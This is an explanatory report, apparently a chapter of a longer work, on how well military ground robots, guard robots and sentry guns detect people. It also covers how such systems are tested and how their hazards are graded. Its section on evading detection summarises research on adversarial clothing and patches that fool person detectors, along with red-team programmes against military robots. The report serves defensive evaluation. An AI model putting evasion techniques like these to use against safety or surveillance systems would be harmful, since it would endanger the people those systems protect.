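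Developers may also unintentionally remove unusual postures from their data. Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined this problem at Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews building solar farms. Labelling months of video by hand is expensive, so software estimates each person's posture and a filter discards the uncertain estimates. Four checks suggested that people who were kneeling, squatting or bent double passed the filter only 26 to 66 per cent as often as everyone else. Those postures made up about 2 per cent of the remaining data. The checks can misclassify posture, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but all four indicated that these postures were disproportionately removed. An army that labels its footage automatically could lose examples of crouching intruders in the same way.

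Agarwal and colleagues also put simulated figures into building-site scenes, first standing and then in postures taken from the site footage. A detector found 55 per cent of the standing figures and about 38 per cent of those in the other postures. A kneeling person is smaller in the image, which could explain the drop by itself. To check, the researchers took 130 figures who were not crowded together and shrank the standing ones to the height of the others. Among these figures, the gap narrowed from 29 points to 18, so outline or visibility must matter too. The detector had learned from only 200 building-site images after its general training, and a better one might show a smaller drop. The researchers' advice to report results separately for each important posture, with the number of examples and a confidence interval, applies to any detector.

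### Three four-legged robots at Aberdeen

The US Army Research Laboratory tested robots for guard duty in July 2022 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. Asylon Robotics, Booz Allen Hamilton, and Ghost Robotics with ARES Security each brought four-legged robots they had readily available, without Army funding. The report labels them Companies A, B and C without revealing which is which. In the scenario, a small unit on foot occupies a position near something worth guarding, and the robot keeps watch while the soldiers do other work.

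Actors followed a script in two settings. Among mock buildings, they stepped out of a shadow, walked behind a building and reappeared, stood behind windows, and got out of a vehicle. For a trail through vegetation, the testers drew up 24 activities, including walking slowly or briskly, carrying an object, walking behind a vehicle, and crouching. They chose from these based on what each robot could do. On the trail, the actors were to be 140 metres from the robot.

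Observers with scientific, engineering and military backgrounds took notes on each run, which suited the laboratory's aim of finding out whether such products had reached a minimum standard and where they needed work. But the report has no count of false alarms, so the detection of all the actors doesn't show that a robot could tell people from other objects, such as bushes.

For the runs among the buildings, the companies also had help that a guard would not have, because the testers told them what activity was coming and let them point and zoom the cameras to suit. Childers and colleagues were concerned about how much the systems depended on users to point them to the right place.

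That help matters because zooming in narrows the view. A camera that covers 60 degrees at its widest would cover less than 7 degrees at tenfold zoom, or a strip about 16 metres wide at 140 metres. Searching all the way round would take about 55 views. At two seconds each, that would take almost two minutes, long enough for someone to walk the 140 metres to the robot.

### What the robots detected

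Company A's robot could not reliably detect people at 140 metres. At about 70 metres, it detected a person walking slowly, but it detected a brisk walker only once in four attempts. The testers moved it forward until it detected an actor reliably, at about 40 metres, though a summary table in the report gives its limit as 30 metres. Even at 40 metres, it failed completely in one run, and in another it took about 20 seconds to detect somebody in view, long enough for a person walking straight towards the robot to cover about 28 metres.

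The robot also consistently detected only one of three actors, who was about 1.88 metres tall and wore a light grey shirt. In one activity, in which people walked behind a vehicle, it missed two other people and then detected the tall one. The testers suspected that the software had a height threshold. That is plausible, but the actors differed in both height and clothing, so the runs cannot show which mattered. An extra run with a short person in the grey shirt would have been useful.

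The software reported only detections that scored above 50 per cent, and one correct detection scored 51. The report does not give scores for the people the robot missed, so readers cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have detected the shorter actors.

Childers and colleagues print the same run notes for Company A under both the buildings and the trail. The run numbers and position markers match the plan for the trail, so the notes are best counted once, as trail runs, and not as separate evidence of how the robot performed among buildings.

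Company B's robot had a camera with 20-fold optical zoom and did much better. From 140 metres, it almost always detected people as soon as they came into clear view. It lost one walker who entered grass, followed another through it, and detected a third only after he had passed it. It also lost a person who crouched with no grass in the way. When the testers repeated that run with the camera zoomed in, the robot kept track of the person throughout. Too few pixels therefore seem to have caused at least part of the problem, but one repeat is weak evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues found that size did not explain everything.

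Among the buildings, the same robot lost track of a person walking in shadow, but again kept track after zooming in. In another run, a person went behind a building and the camera locked on to a door instead. When the person came out on the other side, the software gave them a new number. A soldier relying on the display could count one intruder as two, or believe the first was still behind the building.

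Company C's robot detected most people at 140 metres. Among the buildings, its thermal camera often detected them before its colour camera did, and in one run the colour camera never detected the person. The position of the sun may have been the reason, but the testers had no time to check by having the robot and the actors swap places. The report's summary, however, lists the thermal detections as less reliable. The thermal camera could have been quicker in some runs but less consistent overall, though nobody can tell without counts. For alarm duty, it seems sensible to accept a detection from either camera and let a soldier sort out the extra false alarms.

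Two other problems arose outside the detector. The robot normally detects people while moving, and detection seemed to get worse as the cameras shook. Some people the software detected also appeared on the programmer's screen but not always on the operator's. For the soldier on guard, a person who doesn't appear on the operator's screen has been missed, even if the software detected them. A test of a guard robot should therefore record when the alert reaches the soldier, especially since Companies A and C also had delayed alerts.

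### A draft operating envelope

An army could turn these notes into a draft operating envelope. The example below covers Company B's robot on daytime guard duty, with a soldier checking every alarm. Only that robot's own successes can justify a permission in the envelope, because the other two robots used different software. Their failures still suggest what to test.

| Condition | Draft limit | Relevant runs by Company B's robot | Evidence |
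|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 140 m, in clear view | 9 | It detected a walking person in every run |
| Posture | Upright only | 2 with crouching | It lost one person, and kept track in the repeat with more zoom |
| Lying or crawling | Not approved | 0 | The script had nobody lying down or crawling |
| Grass | Not approved | 3 | It lost one walker, followed one, and detected one late |
| Light | Daylight, no deep shadow | 2 in shadow | It lost one walker, and kept track in the repeat with more zoom |
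| Windows | Not approved | 2 | It missed a person until the operator changed the zoom, then detected two |
| Height of the person | Undecided | 0 comparisons | Companies A and C had trouble with shorter people |
| Robot's own movement | Stationary | 0 on the move | Company C's detection worsened on the move |
| Area watched | A narrow sector chosen by a soldier | 0 unaided searches | Operators directed the camera |
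| False alarms | No figure possible | 0 counted | The notes do not record them |

The range line has the best support, but that support is still weak. By the formula used for the supply vehicle, nine runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as 28 per cent. The army would need 29 such runs to show a rate below 10 per cent. The nine runs also took place on one trail on one day, with a handful of actors, so they are not really independent.

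The lines for posture, grass, light and windows are each based on two or three runs with mixed results. That is enough evidence to justify a restriction but not to lift one. For instance, a single success does not justify the rule "crouching people allowed if zoomed in". If a condition has not been tested at all, the army has no basis for setting a limit and should leave the condition out of the envelope until it has tested it.

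Simple tests could fill some of the gaps. The army could leave the robot watching an empty trail for a week and count the alarms. One false alarm an hour might be bearable for a guard who is already awake, but it would keep waking a four-man team that hoped to sleep. Testers could then repeat the walks with people of different heights in identical uniforms, and have them crouch and crawl at 40, 70 and 140 metres.

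Meanwhile, a commander could use the robot in places that keep it within its limits, such as a gate or a wide gravel strip that nobody can cross without standing in the open, while soldiers watch the long grass. Childers and colleagues similarly judged Company B's system effective for perimeter security in structured places such as a base.

The envelope's one serious weakness is that an intruder can choose to stay outside it. Suppose a robot misses 5 per cent of people who walk upright and 90 per cent of those who crawl, and that one passer-by in a hundred crawls. Its average miss rate is about 6 per cent. But an opponent who has watched the robot for a few nights will crawl, and the robot will miss 90 per cent of such opponents. Averages are reasonable for the supply vehicle, since a wounded soldier does not choose a posture to avoid detection. For a guard robot, the better measure is the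 miss rate for the most effective trick that a determined opponent is likely to find.

### People who try to evade detection

The Marines found their tricks in a day, without access to the software. Researchers have developed a more technical method, printing patterns on patches or clothing that lower a detector's score for the person wearing them. Camouflage is meant to deceive human eyes, but these patterns work on the software, so a human guard may still see the wearer clearly.

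Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a shirt and trousers designed to fool person detectors on two actors. The clothes defeated an undefended detector in 96 per cent of images. They also defeated nine versions of the detector, each with a different published defence, in more than 64 per cent of images for every version. Several of these defences had worked well against small printed patches, which may have given their users a false sense of security.

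The figures are for single images, and the clothes counted as successful if the detector placed no well-fitting box with a score above 0.5. A guard robot might need only a few detections to raise an alarm, but someone walking straight towards a camera shows it much the same view in each image, so the clothes may well keep working. The result is strong evidence that the defences are weak, but it is a poor guide to how often an intruder would reach a guarded camp.

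In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) make the same objection to tests on single images, because a tracker may recover a person whom the detector loses for a moment. An attack's success against colour cameras is also weak evidence that it would work against a system that uses thermal cameras at night. However, researchers have made clothing and patches that work against thermal cameras, and some that work against both kinds at once, so using both does not guarantee detection.

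According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, defences remain fragmented because one that works for a particular camera, distance or type of pattern often fails for others. They recommend combining several partial checks instead of relying on a single fix. Developers can harden the detector itself, and the system can look for tracks that break off suspiciously and treat a disagreement between the colour and thermal cameras as a warning. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on examples of adversarial attacks, and *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) proposes a defence against both patches and patterned clothes.

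The last of these would need tuning on real sites. At Aberdeen, Company C's two cameras disagreed about ordinary actors, possibly just because of the sun. A robot that raised an alarm at every disagreement would catch some disguised intruders but also raise many false alarms.

A simpler precaution is for the robot to report any sizeable approaching object that its software cannot identify. It would then report a cardboard box crossing the road without having to recognise the Marine inside. In the Army's terms, the robot would handle only detection, which prompts a second look, and a soldier would handle classification. This approach would produce alarms for deer, dogs and blown rubbish, so it suits a gravel strip better than a forest edge. It would also miss an intruder who moves slowly enough for the software to treat them as part of the background.

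Little is known about how well the technical attacks work in the field. Most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the software, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The agency therefore started SABER, a two-year programme in which red teams play the enemy and attack military ground robots and drones under realistic conditions. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes nine months of repeated tests on ground vehicles, followed by the same for drones. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that earlier work concentrated too much on the detection model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. Work was still starting in May 2026, when the software company Kitware announced a two-year contract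 that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026).

An army could repeat the Marines' game before those results are available. After every software update, it could give a few inventive soldiers a day to try to reach the robot undetected, and record each attempt, the trick used and the distance at which the alarm sounded. It should also have some of them walk up without a trick, to provide the comparison missing from the Squad X story.

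## Driving near troops, from the Robotic Combat Vehicle to RACER

A collision with one of the four-legged robots at Aberdeen would rarely do serious harm. The US Army has also driven much heavier robots near its soldiers, although the robots' software still had trouble off-road and their ability to detect people was unproven. The Army allows this by grading the risk beforehand, having a named official accept it, and relying more on distance, remote drivers and observers than on the detector.

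### Grading the hazard

US military programmes grade hazards under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident it could cause and how likely that accident is, then use a matrix to turn the two ratings into a risk level. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, and Marginal if it could cost someone at least a day's work. Anything milder is Negligible. The standard also sets thresholds for financial loss and environmental damage.

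| Probability in the life of one vehicle | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

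Any heavy ground robot can kill a soldier by running them over, so the first column applies. The risk stays at Medium or higher unless engineers eliminate the hazard, and under the standard, training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as eliminating it.

The risk level depends heavily on whether a programme counts by the hour, over a vehicle's life or across a fleet. The Department of Defense generally treats a probability below one in a million as Improbable, and each programme must record its own numerical definitions. Suppose the supply vehicle on the farm track does slightly better than its target of one person struck per million hours. Counted by the hour, a collision is Improbable and the risk is Medium. Over a ten-year life of 20,000 hours, the vehicle has about a 2 per cent chance of striking someone, which fits "unlikely but possible" and makes the risk Serious. A fleet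 of a thousand would strike about 20 people in those ten years. The standard describes an Occasional accident in a fleet as one that "will occur several times", so the risk could also be High.

If a programme has no data on how often an accident will happen, its engineers choose a probability level from the verbal descriptions alone. If nobody has tested a detector on prone soldiers, two careful engineers could easily disagree about whether a collision is Remote or Occasional.

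The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is to choose a design without the hazard, followed by design changes that make the accident less likely or less severe, protective devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the supply vehicle, a lower top speed would be a design change, and the separate radar brake would be a protective device. Closing the track to soldiers cut dangerous encounters a hundredfold in the earlier calculation, but it is a procedure and so falls in the lowest group. The low ranking makes sense because procedures stop working when people are tired, wounded or badly briefed. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures alone where an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical.

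### Grading software by its control over the hazard

The Department of Defense treats software differently because it considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and impossible to derive from historical data. Engineers instead grade software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has over the hazard. The combined grade determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

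| Category | What the software does | Minimum work if a mistake could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no assured way for anything else to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as category 1 |
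| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | Same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no safety information | None |

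If the detector alone decides whether the supply vehicle brakes, it belongs in category 1. Adding the radar brake would probably move it to category 2, but the required work would stay the same because a mistake could still kill someone. Replacing automatic braking with a warning to a remote driver might not reduce the work either, if the driver has to brake as soon as the warning appears.

This system avoids the need to invent a failure rate for software, which is sensible for ordinary code but suits a neural-network detector less well. Reading the code reveals little about which people the network will miss, because that depends mainly on numbers it learned from training images. Staged encounters can measure the miss rate, at least for the conditions tested. The "in-depth" testing is therefore the most useful part of the work, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate. Civil performance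 levels have a similar gap, since they count equipment faults.

A programme can also leave the work unfinished. If the software is in category 1 and could kill, the programme manager must then record its contribution to the risk as High and decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* lists a later version, with Change 1, as current. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, the safety process must assess hazards connected with artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons.

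### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, an official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, and Pentagon acquisition rules determine which official. The service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. Counting the supply vehicle's collisions by the hour instead of over its lifetime could therefore move the decision from a senior official to the programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the vehicle on time.

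For Serious and High risks, a user representative at a level equivalent to the accepting official's must also agree. In a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed, so soldiers have someone who can object on their behalf. Under the standard, engineers must consider hazards to the public, but members of the public, such as a farmer who uses the same track, have no such representative.

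Before soldiers use a system in a test or exercise, the Army also requires a safety release, which is formal permission to use it. The Army Test and Evaluation Command issues each release for a particular event. The release describes the known hazards and sets limits, which for a ground robot might include a maximum speed, a stand-off distance and a ban on driving at night. A release for one exercise on a cleared range is little evidence that the robot could safely drive through a camp where soldiers are asleep.

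The standard requires programmes to reassess the risk if accident reports or users' experience show that it is higher than expected. But it defines a "mishap" as an event that results in unintended harm or damage. If an observer stops a robot two metres from a soldier, the event does not count as a mishap, although the detector may have failed completely. The Army would need to log such stops as carefully as collisions.

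### Test procedures and the gap between them

The Army's general procedure for testing ground robots dates from June 2008. According to EverySpec's summary in *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), it is meant to ensure that designers build in safety measures and control hazards to an acceptable level.

A companion procedure, the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), covers remotely driven vehicles and explicitly excludes autonomously controlled ones. Most of its precautions do not depend on the robot detecting anybody, so they would also be useful for autonomous vehicles.

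Any robot that could injure or kill must have an independent emergency stop, which testers check before any other testing or training. It must also have distinctive lights that warn people nearby when it moves. Testers set stand-off distances in front of, behind and to the sides of the robot, allowing for it to move without a command or accelerate at full throttle.

Such a distance can be much longer than the normal stopping distance. Suppose a fault opens the throttle while the supply vehicle is travelling at 5 metres a second, and the vehicle accelerates by 3 metres per second every second. An observer takes two seconds to press the emergency stop, and the brakes take another half-second to act. By then the vehicle has covered 22 metres and reached 12.5 metres a second, so it needs another 19.5 metres to stop. Anyone ahead of it should be more than 41 metres away, although it normally stops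 from 5 metres a second in 5.6 metres. Even from a standstill, it would travel about 16 metres after such a fault.

The 2010 procedure also tests what the remote driver can see. Testers measure the view of every camera at its extreme settings, then time how long the driver takes to check one camera's blind spot with another camera. For each area that stays hidden whatever the driver does, they judge whether a person could fit inside. In another test, they weaken the radio link step by step until it fails, then wait at least three minutes to see whether the robot does anything undocumented.

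Ten years later, the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center published *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020), a procedure for testing whether self-driving vehicles can operate on public roads and in car parks. The obstacles include adults and children, stationary and moving, and testers vary the speed, weather, light and road surface. The first run is deliberately easy, with the vehicle driving straight ahead on a dry road in clear daylight with no obstacle.

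Testers record separately whether the vehicle observed an obstacle, recognised it and responded correctly. This is useful because it can show which part of the software failed. Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, observed a pedestrian but never recognised her as one, and a record of only its final response would not have shown that.

The procedure lets testers choose the number of runs according to how small an effect they want to detect. For a stationary adult, it lists five speed bands, four kinds of weather, five light conditions and two surfaces, or 200 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10 for every combination, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 29 runs without a miss in each, or 5,800 in all. Testers therefore run a carefully chosen sample, which can show that fog or speed makes detection worse but includes few runs of any one combination. The procedure does not list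 a person lying down as a separate condition. If developers change the software during the tests, the test officer may ask for earlier scenarios to be repeated but does not have to.

The 2020 procedure uses paved road and improved gravel, so it does not cover a driverless vehicle among soldiers in tall grass. In *Test Operation Procedures for Autonomous MRZR*, Mason, Carruth and colleagues (2018) presented a test procedure for a driverless version of a light off-road vehicle. They expected such vehicles to match or exceed the mobility of crewed ones. That requirement is useful for getting supplies across rough ground, but a vehicle could meet it and still fail to detect a soldier in its path.

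### Observers and remote drivers for the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) was the Army's main attempt to put large robots alongside combat units. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army originally planned three versions, of up to 10, 20 and 30 tons, to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. In 2020, the Army announced contracts for four light prototypes from QinetiQ and four medium ones from Textron. By 2023 it was concentrating on the light version, and in 2024 it switched to a single common chassis.

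In the summer of 2022, soldiers drove prototypes over varied ground at Fort Hood, Texas, in tests that also covered avoiding obstacles and firing on the move. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, who managed the programme, told C4ISRNET that a safety observer had followed every vehicle in case of an incident. "We need to move away from that," he said, especially if the Army wanted to field "provably safe" systems.

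An observer can guard well against a robot veering off course, but has more difficulty detecting people in front of it. The plans allowed the light vehicle to be about 2.4 metres high and 2.2 metres wide, so an observer following directly behind could easily fail to see a soldier lying in its path.

Observers also make the results harder to interpret. If a robot completes an exercise without hitting anyone, the robot and its observer were safe together, but the detector may have contributed little. To measure the detector's performance, testers would have to record every person the robot met, how far away it first detected them and whether the observer stepped in. Without those records, testers could not tell from a clean exercise whether it was safe to remove the observer.

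The soldiers driving the robots had most of the responsibility for noticing people. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* describes this arrangement at Fort Irwin, California, in 2024. Five soldiers rode in a control vehicle behind two robots. One soldier drove the vehicle, and two teams of two operated the robots by radio. They had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in open country, and within about 500 metres among trees or buildings. This kept them within range of enemy guns and anti-tank missiles, which largely defeated the purpose of sending robots ahead.

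Later that summer, a cavalry unit planned to run four robots from two control vehicles. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* reports that it needed a third. If each vehicle carried five soldiers, the unit used 15 people to operate four robots. Remote driving avoided relying on an unproven detector but put more soldiers at risk from the enemy. A less cautious army might reasonably reject this tradeoff, particularly where few people were likely to be in the way.

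Satellite links could let the operators stay farther back but would lengthen the delay. Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, was concerned about delays above roughly 250 milliseconds, according to Breaking Defense. Drivers might overcorrect the robot's steering, and a shot could miss its target and hit something else.

A driver's inattention endangers a person on the track more than the delay does. At 20 miles an hour, or about 9 metres a second, a quarter-second delay adds only 2.2 metres to the stopping distance, while a driver who takes three seconds to notice a soldier on the screen adds nearly 27 metres. A broken link is more dangerous still, because nobody is watching the track. A robot that stops when it loses contact is safest for the troops around it, although it may stop under fire.

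### Software that needed help, and missions that needed less

The Army expected to depend on remote driving for years because its software struggled off-road. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official who said of a software assessment in June 2024 that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." Another official said that soldiers often had to step in. Neither remark is specifically about detecting people, but a detector is of limited use if the driver has to keep taking over for other reasons, and frequent interventions make it hard to measure how the robot would have behaved alone.

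The Army meanwhile considered giving the first vehicles simpler work. Dean suggested that they could lay smoke to hide soldiers. An industry source suggested that they could clear lanes through minefields with explosive line charges, and speculated that a robot armed with an anti-tank missile could keep watch two kilometres ahead of a fixed position.

These jobs reduce the number of friendly soldiers the robot is likely to meet, much as closing the track did for the supply vehicle, but they still require care when robots and soldiers are close together. A robot laying smoke may blind its own cameras, so its driver should finish any movement near troops first. A robot clearing a lane through a minefield works where soldiers intend to follow, and everyone must be well away before the charge explodes. A robot keeping watch from a fixed position has the easiest driving task because it hardly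 moves.

### Add-on systems to detect personnel

The Army also paid companies to develop separate systems for detecting people around its vehicles. Charles River Analytics received $1.7 million for one called ASIMOV. Rees (2023), in *New Personnel Safety System for US Army Autonomous Ground Systems*, reports that ASIMOV uses cameras to track moving and stationary people all around the vehicle, day and night. It does not use lidar or radar because the enemy could detect their signals.

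That is a good reason near the front, but leaving out lidar and radar removes two sensors that might detect a person the cameras miss. If the main driving software also uses cameras, both systems may miss the same camouflaged soldier. An army could allow lidar or radar in rear areas, where the risk of being detected is lower and more people are around.

The company also says that ASIMOV will distinguish friendly from hostile people and anticipate their intentions. These judgements are much harder than detecting a person, and the supply vehicle can brake without them. A safety system that brakes only for people it considers friendly would endanger civilians, prisoners and any soldier it misjudged. It would be safer to keep braking separate from identification, so that a mistake about who somebody is cannot prevent the vehicle from braking.

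Stratom received a contract for a similar kit for the light RCV. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the kit would identify people and objects close to the vehicle and pass the information to the operator and the robot's own computer, which would respond. The company planned to test it first on one of its own robots. Because the kit is separate, the Army could fit it to several kinds of vehicle. But if it relied on the main computer to stop the vehicle, it would offer less protection than an independent brake, because a fault in that computer could keep the vehicle moving even after the kit had correctly reported a soldier.

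Both accounts describe what the companies intended to build and contain no test results. The most useful result would be the distance at which each system first detects a prone soldier in uniform. Mounting a kit on a heavier vehicle would not change that distance much if the sensors stayed at the same height, but it could affect whether the vehicle could stop within it.

### The halt in 2025 and the turn to commercial software

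In 2025, the Army dropped a planned RCV contract for Textron and moved the money to higher priorities. By August, it was asking industry about a cheaper robot costing no more than $650,000.

That month, the Army also gave Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI a total of $15.5 million to fit their commercial driving software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, light open trucks that normally carry a squad of soldiers. The companies were to deliver prototypes for soldiers to try in May 2026. But within weeks the Army let each company choose its own vehicle instead, according to Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*.

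An Army spokesperson attributed the change to advances in the technology and the growing number of companies in the field. An unnamed industry official offered other possible reasons, including "potential safety risks", deficiencies that made the truck a poor choice for driverless use, and the low value of the contracts. This is weak evidence that safety drove the decision, because the industry official did not specify the risks and the Army's explanation is also plausible.

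The new plan lets companies start with vehicles they already know, which is probably safer than hurriedly adapting an unfamiliar truck. But it also makes their detectors harder to compare. If one company's robot stops short of a mannequin and another's hits it, the first may have a better detector or better brakes. The Army could separate these causes by recording when each robot first detects the mannequin as well as where it stops.

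### RACER's robots at Fort Knox

While the RCV struggled, DARPA was developing faster off-road driving in its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme, which aims to at least match the speed of a human driver. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes Army engineers using a heavy RACER vehicle in a breaching exercise at Fort Hood in October 2025. The task was to clear a lane through a minefield with a line charge, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy at Fort Irwin used smaller RACER vehicles for long-range scouting.

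These exercises suggest that off-road driving had improved considerably since the 2024 assessment, at least in this programme. At higher speeds, the detector must also detect people from farther away. At 15 metres a second, the supply vehicle would need more than 35 metres to stop, about twice the distance it needs at 10.

The most complete demonstration took place at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an Army article, reports that an operator received a simulated warning from satellite images and assigned the mission to four robots. To set a route, the operator only had to mark a square on the map over passable ground. The vehicles then used their own sensors to read the terrain.

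One robot went ahead while the others waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for instructions. Two more robots moved up to cover it, and after a human approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. In this account, the lead robot was carrying the closed box with a drone inside, whereas Digi24 had described the box as the object the robot detected. One of the Army's photographs shows a mock enemy vehicle damaged in the demonstration.

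The demonstration showed that the robots could search an area as a team and wait for approval. Because a vehicle is a much easier target to judge than a person, for the reasons Self and colleagues gave, the demonstration does not establish how well the robots detect people, or whether they would have stopped for a soldier lying on the hillside.

The operators received each detection as an image cropped from the robot's view. This saves radio capacity and lets them judge a target quickly. But an image cropped tightly round a vehicle may leave out a civilian standing ten metres away. Before approving a shot, the operator should be able to see the whole scene, and preferably a recent view from another robot. The software also sends no crop for a person it fails to detect.

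US European Command had asked for the demonstration because it wanted to send robots beyond its own front-line troops. Driving is easier there because the robots would meet few friendly soldiers, but identifying people is harder because those they did meet might be enemy soldiers, civilians or a returning friendly patrol.

According to Tom's Hardware, DARPA scheduled further tests with serving soldiers for December, and its testers also considered the robots ready to carry food and ammunition. Supply missions would bring the robots back among friendly troops, where a detector that works well on enemy vehicles is of little help. For these missions, the most valuable measurement from trials with soldiers would be how often the robots fail to detect a soldier.

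The Army has similar trials under way. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports on a live-fire demonstration in November, and *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports on plans to try supply robots at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. Cold conditions could make people easier or harder to detect. A warm face stands out against snow in a thermal image, but thick clothing hides much of the body's heat, and white camouflage would make a soldier harder to detect with an ordinary camera. Results from a summer exercise in Texas would therefore be a poor basis for approving a robot for use in the Arctic.

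### An armed robot on four legs

An armed robot near troops needs a stand-off distance for its weapon as well as for its movement. One current armed robot is CODiAQ, a four-legged machine that Skyborne Technologies builds on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60. It can carry a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. One soldier operates it with a handheld controller, but it walks and navigates on its own. A sight on the robot detects targets and calculates the aim.

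CODiAQ passed a safety check in 2026, which allowed it to begin operational testing. The Army Test and Evaluation Command carried out the check at Aberdeen, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site. Skyborne is to supply 14 robots and 28 weapon modules under a $6.5 million contract. The government's programme manager planned live-fire training for October 2026.

The check is more meaningful than a maker's own assurance because an independent organisation did it. However, passing it means soldiers may test the robot under controlled conditions, and does not by itself show that the sight can tell an armed person from an unarmed one. That may be acceptable for a first live-fire exercise, because the Army can keep everyone behind the firing line, use targets it has placed itself and leave each shot to the operator.

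Those restrictions become harder to keep as the exercises grow more realistic. The Army's 2010 procedure bases stand-off distances on where a vehicle could go without a command. For CODiAQ, testers would also have to consider where its weapon could point if the robot turned, stumbled or fell, because a soldier standing safely to one side of the walking robot might be in the line of fire a second later.

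## Sentry guns on the Korean border

A gun bolted to a concrete tower avoids some of CODiAQ's problems. It cannot stumble, its builders know exactly which ground it can hit, and an army can keep everyone off that ground. The border between the two Koreas seems ideal for such a gun. The armies face each other across the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, with the Military Demarcation Line down the middle. Two South Korean companies built armed sentries suited to it. Samsung Techwin made the SGR-A1, which it marketed as the SGR-1, and DoDAAM made the Super aEgis II.

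### From detection to fire

The SGR-A1 searches with a low-light camera and a thermal camera. Its software is meant to distinguish humans from animals and other objects, according to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007). Once the software or the operator selects a target, a separate tracking unit follows it while the first two cameras keep searching. Samsung Techwin's sales brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, presents this as a way to avoid blind spots. It should at least keep the gun from missing a second intruder because it is tracking the first.

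The robot alerts a command centre and challenges the person through a loudspeaker. It asks for an access code and checks the answer with voice recognition, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) described an operator who listens and watches by video, then may order the robot to fire. The Super aEgis II normally follows much the same sequence, with one operator handling several guns.

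The code is a limited way to tell people apart. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel three kilometres, and the robot would also have to pick up the reply. Even when the exchange works, it only separates South Korean soldiers who know the code from everyone else. A defector does not know it, and a wounded or deafened soldier may be unable to answer.

### The claimed ranges

The ranges below are manufacturers' claims. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports those for the SGR-A1, and the military news site StrategyPage (2011, 2020) reports those for the Super aEgis II.

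| | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a person by day | 3.2 km | 3 km |
| Detects a person at night | 1.6 km | 2.2 km |
| Weapon's effective range | 800 m (light machine gun) | 2 km (heavy machine gun) |

None of these figures comes with a detection probability, a false-alarm rate or the person's posture. Accounts of the SGR-A1's range also disagree, with TribLive putting it at 2½ miles (4 kilometres). South Korea's procurement agency claimed in 2021 that an unarmed robot running on a rail could detect movement by an object 30 centimetres square at more than 1 kilometre by day and more than 200 metres at night (Janes, 2021). That is still only a claim, but it is more useful because it specifies the object's size, which is not much smaller than a crawling person seen head-on.

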